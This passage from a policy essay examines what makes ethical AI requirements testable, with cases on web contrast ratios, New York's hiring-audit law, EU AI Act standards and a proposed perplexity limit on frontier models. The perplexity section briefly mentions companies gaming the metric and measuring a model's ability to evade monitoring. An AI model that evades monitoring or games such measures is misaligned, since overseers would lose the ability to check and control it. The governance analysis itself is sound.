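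## What separates methods that yield testable requirements from those that do not

A list of possible harms, like those people wrote in the *Farsight* experiment, gives an engineer nothing to test until someone turns an entry into a requirement. The cases so far suggest that a requirement must meet five conditions to affect the product. It must specify a measurable property of the system, a threshold for that property, and a procedure for checking whether the system meets the threshold. Someone must have the authority to set the threshold, and failing to meet it must have a consequence. If these conditions are right, good requirements that lack one of them should be rare.

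### Trying to refute the conditions

A testable requirement must specify a property that people can observe, but it need not be one they can measure. Anyone can see whether a coffee maker refuses to brew without its container, or whether an airport scanner shows an outline in place of a passenger's body. Even this weaker condition excludes a lot of guidance. Nguyen and colleagues collected 686 passages on fairness in AI from 65 blog posts, reports and similar documents. Of the passages, 231 dealt with the causes of unfairness and only 78 with what a fairness requirement is. A team that reads mostly about causes will learn to check its training data, but may still not know what the finished system has to do.

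A prohibition such as "The site shall not show who has viewed a file" has a threshold of zero, which is so obvious that nobody writes it down. Words like "fair" and "quickly" have no obvious threshold.

A team has to write down how to measure a requirement whenever competent people might otherwise measure it in different ways. The battery cage rule can give a floor area without explaining how to measure it, but the safety benchmarks need a written procedure, because five scorers rated anywhere from 12% to 97% of the same answers unsafe.

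Authority is harder to defend as a condition for testability. A student with no authority over a bank could write that its credit model shall have error rates for men and women within three percentage points of each other. That requirement is testable, even though the bank has no reason to run the test. The same is true of consequences. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, its capability thresholds became no harder to measure, but crossing one mattered less.

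An observable property, a threshold and a procedure make a requirement testable, while authority and a consequence make it binding. These five conditions don't ensure that the requirement is a good one. The hospital software that predicted costs instead of needs could have met them all, so a team has to check separately for construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what it is meant to.

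The table below applies the conditions to the methods described so far. It covers only what each method requires, because a good team can add whatever is missing.

| Method | Observable property | Threshold | Procedure | Who has authority | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value sensitive design | Sometimes, as with the cookie plug-in | The team may set one | The team may choose one | Not specified | None |
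| IEEE 7000 | Usually, in the system requirements | Recommended | The team chooses | Managers | The company decides |
| Ethical user stories | Often | Sometimes | Ordinary acceptance testing | Product owner | The story stays unfinished |
| Ethics checklists | In some items | The team may set one | The team may choose one | Often unclear | Often just an explanation |
| Impact assessments | In some safeguards | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes a senior official or regulator | Sometimes a refusal |
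| Safety cases | Yes, in the narrower claims | Usually, in the narrower claims | Yes | A regulator or, for frontier AI, mostly the developer | No permission to operate, where the law requires a case |
| Behaviour specifications | Yes, in specific rules | Rarely | Sometimes | The company | The company decides |

Safety cases come closest to meeting every condition, probably because their writers originally had to persuade a regulator who could refuse approval. The other methods miss different conditions. Officials can withhold approval under Canada's impact assessments, but the assessments give them no limit on bias to apply. A behaviour specification often contains rules that a tester could already check, but nobody outside the company can reject a model that breaks them. More precise wording would therefore improve Canada's assessments more than OpenAI's specification.

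### Contrast ratios on a million home pages

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium, turn a value into tests about as well as any document does. The value is that disabled people should be able to use the web. For people with weak eyesight, this means that text has to stand out from its background, which the guidelines measure with a formula:

> contrast ratio = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

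L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black text on a white page scores 1.05 / 0.05 = 21. According to HTTP Archive, the standard most sites aim for requires at least 4.5 for ordinary text and 3 for large text. On a white page, ordinary grey text with a luminance of 0.181 passes with 4.55, while a slightly lighter grey of 0.184 fails with 4.49.

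The consortium recorded how it arrived at the contrast ratio of 4.5. An older standard recommended a ratio of 3 for people with normal sight, and the consortium multiplied this by 1.5 to make up for the contrast sensitivity that people have typically lost by about age 80. Critics can dispute either number or the formula. HTTP Archive notes that the ratios do not cover every form of colour blindness and that a newer method is designed to match human perception more closely.

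Each year WebAIM, an accessibility organisation based at Utah State University, automatically checks the home pages of a million popular websites. In 2026, 95.9% of them had at least one detectable failure, down from 97.8% in 2019 (*This still not for everyone*). The average number of errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1 in a year (WebAIM, *Tolerating Inaccessibility*). Low-contrast text appeared on 83.9% of the pages, up from 79.1% (Agiledrop, *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*).

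The 95.9% failure rate can overstate how inaccessible pages are, because a single pale caption is enough to fail a page. WebAIM (2025) found five or fewer errors on 23.4% of the pages it surveyed. But the rate can also understate the problem, since software misses many barriers, and a page with no detected errors may still be unusable for some people.

The same six kinds of error, including low contrast and missing form labels, make up 96% of the total. All have well-known fixes. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* attributes their persistence partly to organisations that rank accessibility below other priorities, much as AI companies put launch dates ahead of fairness.

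Consequences for breaking accessibility rules may explain some of the differences between sites. In 2025, home pages ending in ".gov", which American public bodies use, averaged 19.6 accessibility errors, while those of shopping sites averaged 71.2. US federal agencies have been legally required to make their websites accessible for decades. But shopping pages may also be more complex, which tends to mean more errors. An EU accessibility law has applied to many online services since June 2025. The survey's results got worse over the following year, but it covers sites worldwide, so this doesn't show that the law failed.

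A requirement can therefore be easy to test and widely known, and most people can still fail to meet it. The test is useful anyway. Anyone can run it, so people know that home pages became less accessible between 2025 and 2026, whereas nobody can say with similar confidence whether hiring software became fairer.

The survey also shows how people can meet a requirement without achieving its purpose. Images need a text description that software can read aloud to blind users. In 2025, 13.4% of the images with a description had an unhelpful one, such as "image", a file name or a repetition of nearby text. A check for missing descriptions would pass these images, though blind users would learn little from them. Some of these descriptions are probably the result of carelessness rather than an attempt to game the check. A better test would be to read each description to several people and ask them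 to pick the matching photo out of four, but this would cost far more than an automatic scan.

### New York's hiring audits have no pass mark

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required an annual independent bias audit of certain automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group selected most often. The law therefore defines an observable property and a procedure for measuring it, but sets no threshold for the ratio.

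The employer with the résumé screener could commission an audit, publish the ratio of 0.53, notify the candidates, keep using the software, and still comply fully with Local Law 144. Yet the ratio is far below the federal four-fifths guideline and could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit.

The case for this design is that the city did not have to choose a definition of fairness for every employer, and that applicants, journalists and regulators could judge the published numbers for themselves. But this works only if employers publish the numbers. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers' websites and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

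The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that play a large part in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. When a company has no published audit, someone looking at its website can't tell whether it doesn't use such a tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. A pass mark would not solve this, and might make it worse by giving companies with poor ratios another reason to decide that the law does not apply to them.

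The published audits are also narrow. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) analysed all 44 reports they knew to be public in early November 2024, which covered 116 audits. They note that even some auditors who do this work have argued that the audits do not fully evaluate a hiring tool. *Null Compliance* objects to the term "bias audit" because the law considers only one type of bias, and only for race and gender. A tool could therefore reject nearly every disabled applicant and still have perfect ratios for race and gender.

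In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer protection department had found one problem among 32 companies. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 cases of possible non-compliance that the department had missed. A gap that large suggests that the officials had no shared procedure for deciding whether an employer complies, though the city may also not have looked very hard.

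According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Fines start at only $500, according to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026), and an employer will worry about even a large fine only if someone is likely to notice the breach.

### Who writes the tests for the EU's AI Act

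The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against thresholds they have defined in advance, but it does not specify those thresholds. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the EU expects technical standards to explain how developers can show that their system meets this requirement.

In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write these standards. Both are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. A joint committee of experts, many of them from companies, drafts the text. If the Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a developer who follows it meets the legal duties it covers. Developers may use another method, but they have to show that it is good enough, so most will probably follow the standard.

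CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline for the standards, and the delay was a major reason why the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties. In October 2025 they shortened their procedures, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The first draft to reach public comment, that same month, was on quality management. Such a standard mostly covers how a company organises its work. An auditor can check that, but it gives an engineer no limit on how many errors a system may make.

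In 2021, when the Act was still a draft, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making despite having little experience with fundamental rights. The résumé screener, for example, would count as high-risk, and whether it passes depends on which fairness measure a standard requires. That choice affects who gets a job interview, and an engineer on a standards committee has no special authority to make it. Large companies can also pay staff to attend years of meetings, which few charities can afford.

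Defenders of the system can reply that the Commission may reject a standard or write its own specifications if the standards are late or inadequate. Courts can still find that a product discriminates even if it meets every standard. And engineers are the right people to answer many questions, such as how many recordings a tester needs to measure the accuracy of speech recognition.

This is a good defence of standards for measurement, but it works less well for fairness, where choosing what to measure already settles part of the question of rights. Lawmakers could choose the fairness measure and the largest acceptable gap, and leave the test procedure to the standards bodies. But lawmakers are slow, and they would have to do this for many uses, from exams to border control. A standard could instead tell each developer to choose a measure and justify it, but then the company selling the product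 would decide the question of rights instead of the standards committee.

The people affected by the choice should be able to read it, whoever makes it, but European standards usually cost money. In a 2024 case about toy safety, the EU's highest court ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing standards that form part of EU law.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Such a limit requires a way to measure intelligence. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), arguing that companies could use it to compare their models and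 to inform shared safety standards.

Language models learn first by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well they do it. The model reads a passage in small pieces, called tokens, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next, then:

> loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N
>
> perplexity = e^loss

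A model that gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. This means its average uncertainty is the same as for a choice between four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a perplexity that companies agree not to go below until their safeguards are ready.

Perplexity has some advantages over the computing power used in training, the usual basis for legal thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers it because much recent progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses that number to define a frontier model, so this threshold, though fairly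 easy for regulators to check, may already miss some of the most capable models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes OpenAI's openness and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks.

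| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would leave uncontrolled. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier (52%, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, especially once companies have a reason to focus on what the limit doesn't cover. Halving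 the speed could be valuable, but models would still become more capable while companies worked on the safeguards.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he argues that a company could, at almost no cost, adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.

Perplexity is sensitive to how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose one model treats "unbelievable" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/8, while another splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both models give the word a one in eight chance, but their perplexities are 8 and 2. Mowshowitz cites such differences as a reason companies' scores are hard to compare. An auditor could remove this difference by calculating loss per character on text that none of the companies had seen.

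It would be harder to stop a company from doing less pretraining and more reinforcement learning. Kaplan fears that a limit would encourage this and that the resulting models could be less safe. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks something well can stop doing so once people have a reason to change it. Until now, AI companies wanted low perplexity because it gave them better models, and nobody gained by making it look high. A limit would give companies a reason to make it look high, so the past relationship between perplexity and capability is weak evidence of what would happen under a limit.

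Kaplan would also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research, and would have outside auditors work inside the companies. Several measures are harder to game at once, but these are less exact than perplexity. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the steps on a capability index, like those on an IQ scale, depend on modelling assumptions, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not equal one from 140 to 150. This matters less for a limit than for a forecast, because a limit of 150 only needs the index to rank models in roughly the right order.

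The proposals are weakest on authority and consequences. In Kaplan's summary of Pachocki's idea, each company would adopt the common limits and commit not to cross them early. Anthropic's unilateral commitment to pause lasted less than two and a half years. An agreement would partly answer Anthropic's complaint that rivals would not stop, but the companies would still need a way to check that the others were complying and a response if they were not.

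### When to leave a decision to judgment

A limit on perplexity would apply equally to a dangerous model and a harmless one with the same score. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers limits based instead on an assessment of each company's risk. Done well, these would be ideal, because they would give a company a reason to choose a safer method even if it were ten times less efficient. But risk assessment is subjective, so these limits offer less protection against a malicious or incompetent government.

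Some ethical questions have no sensible measurement. Consider a company that wants to sell a chatbot that imitates customers' dead relatives. Testers can measure how often it gets a fact wrong or upsets someone, but people have to discuss whether the company should offer it to a grieving child, because those measurements can't answer that. A threshold can also end a useful discussion too early. Once a company limits a fairness gap to five percentage points, people may stop worrying about a gap of 4.9, whoever it affects. And a team can only write requirements for problems it has thought of, while an experienced person may notice a new one.

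These are good reasons not to turn every ethical question into a number. But other people can still check how someone used their judgment. Judges decide hard cases without a formula, and they have to publish reasons that a higher court can overturn. The company with the chatbot could set up a panel and adopt a similar rule:

> The company shall not release a product that imitates a real person until the ethics panel has recorded its decision, its reasons and the evidence it considered. *Test: an auditor compares the release date of every such product with the panel's records. The company passes if each release followed a recorded approval.*

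This requirement applies to the company's process, not the product, and a panel could satisfy it with two careless paragraphs. A stronger check would be to give 40 of the panel's old cases to a second panel that does not know the first panel's decisions. If each panel approves half of the cases, they would agree on about 20 by chance. Agreement on 36 would mean that the decisions depend mostly on the cases, while agreement on 23 would mean that they depend mostly on who is on the panel. In the second situation, the company should at least write clearer guidance. High agreement would not prove the panels right, because colleagues can share a blind spot. The company could also compare the harms that the panel expected from each product with customers' complaints after a year.

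Judgment is least trustworthy when the person judging gains from a particular answer. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date is poorly suited to decide whether a fairness gap is "acceptable". A limit set months earlier by someone else would help more here than in the panel's discussion of grief.

One drawback of checking is that people speak less freely when a lawyer may later read what they said, which was one of Selbst's worries about impact assessments. The Data Ethics Canvas seems to work partly because people feel safe voicing vague doubts in a workshop, and keeping a full record could make them less willing to do so. A company could leave the workshop unrecorded and check only the decision that follows, as long as someone is required to make one.
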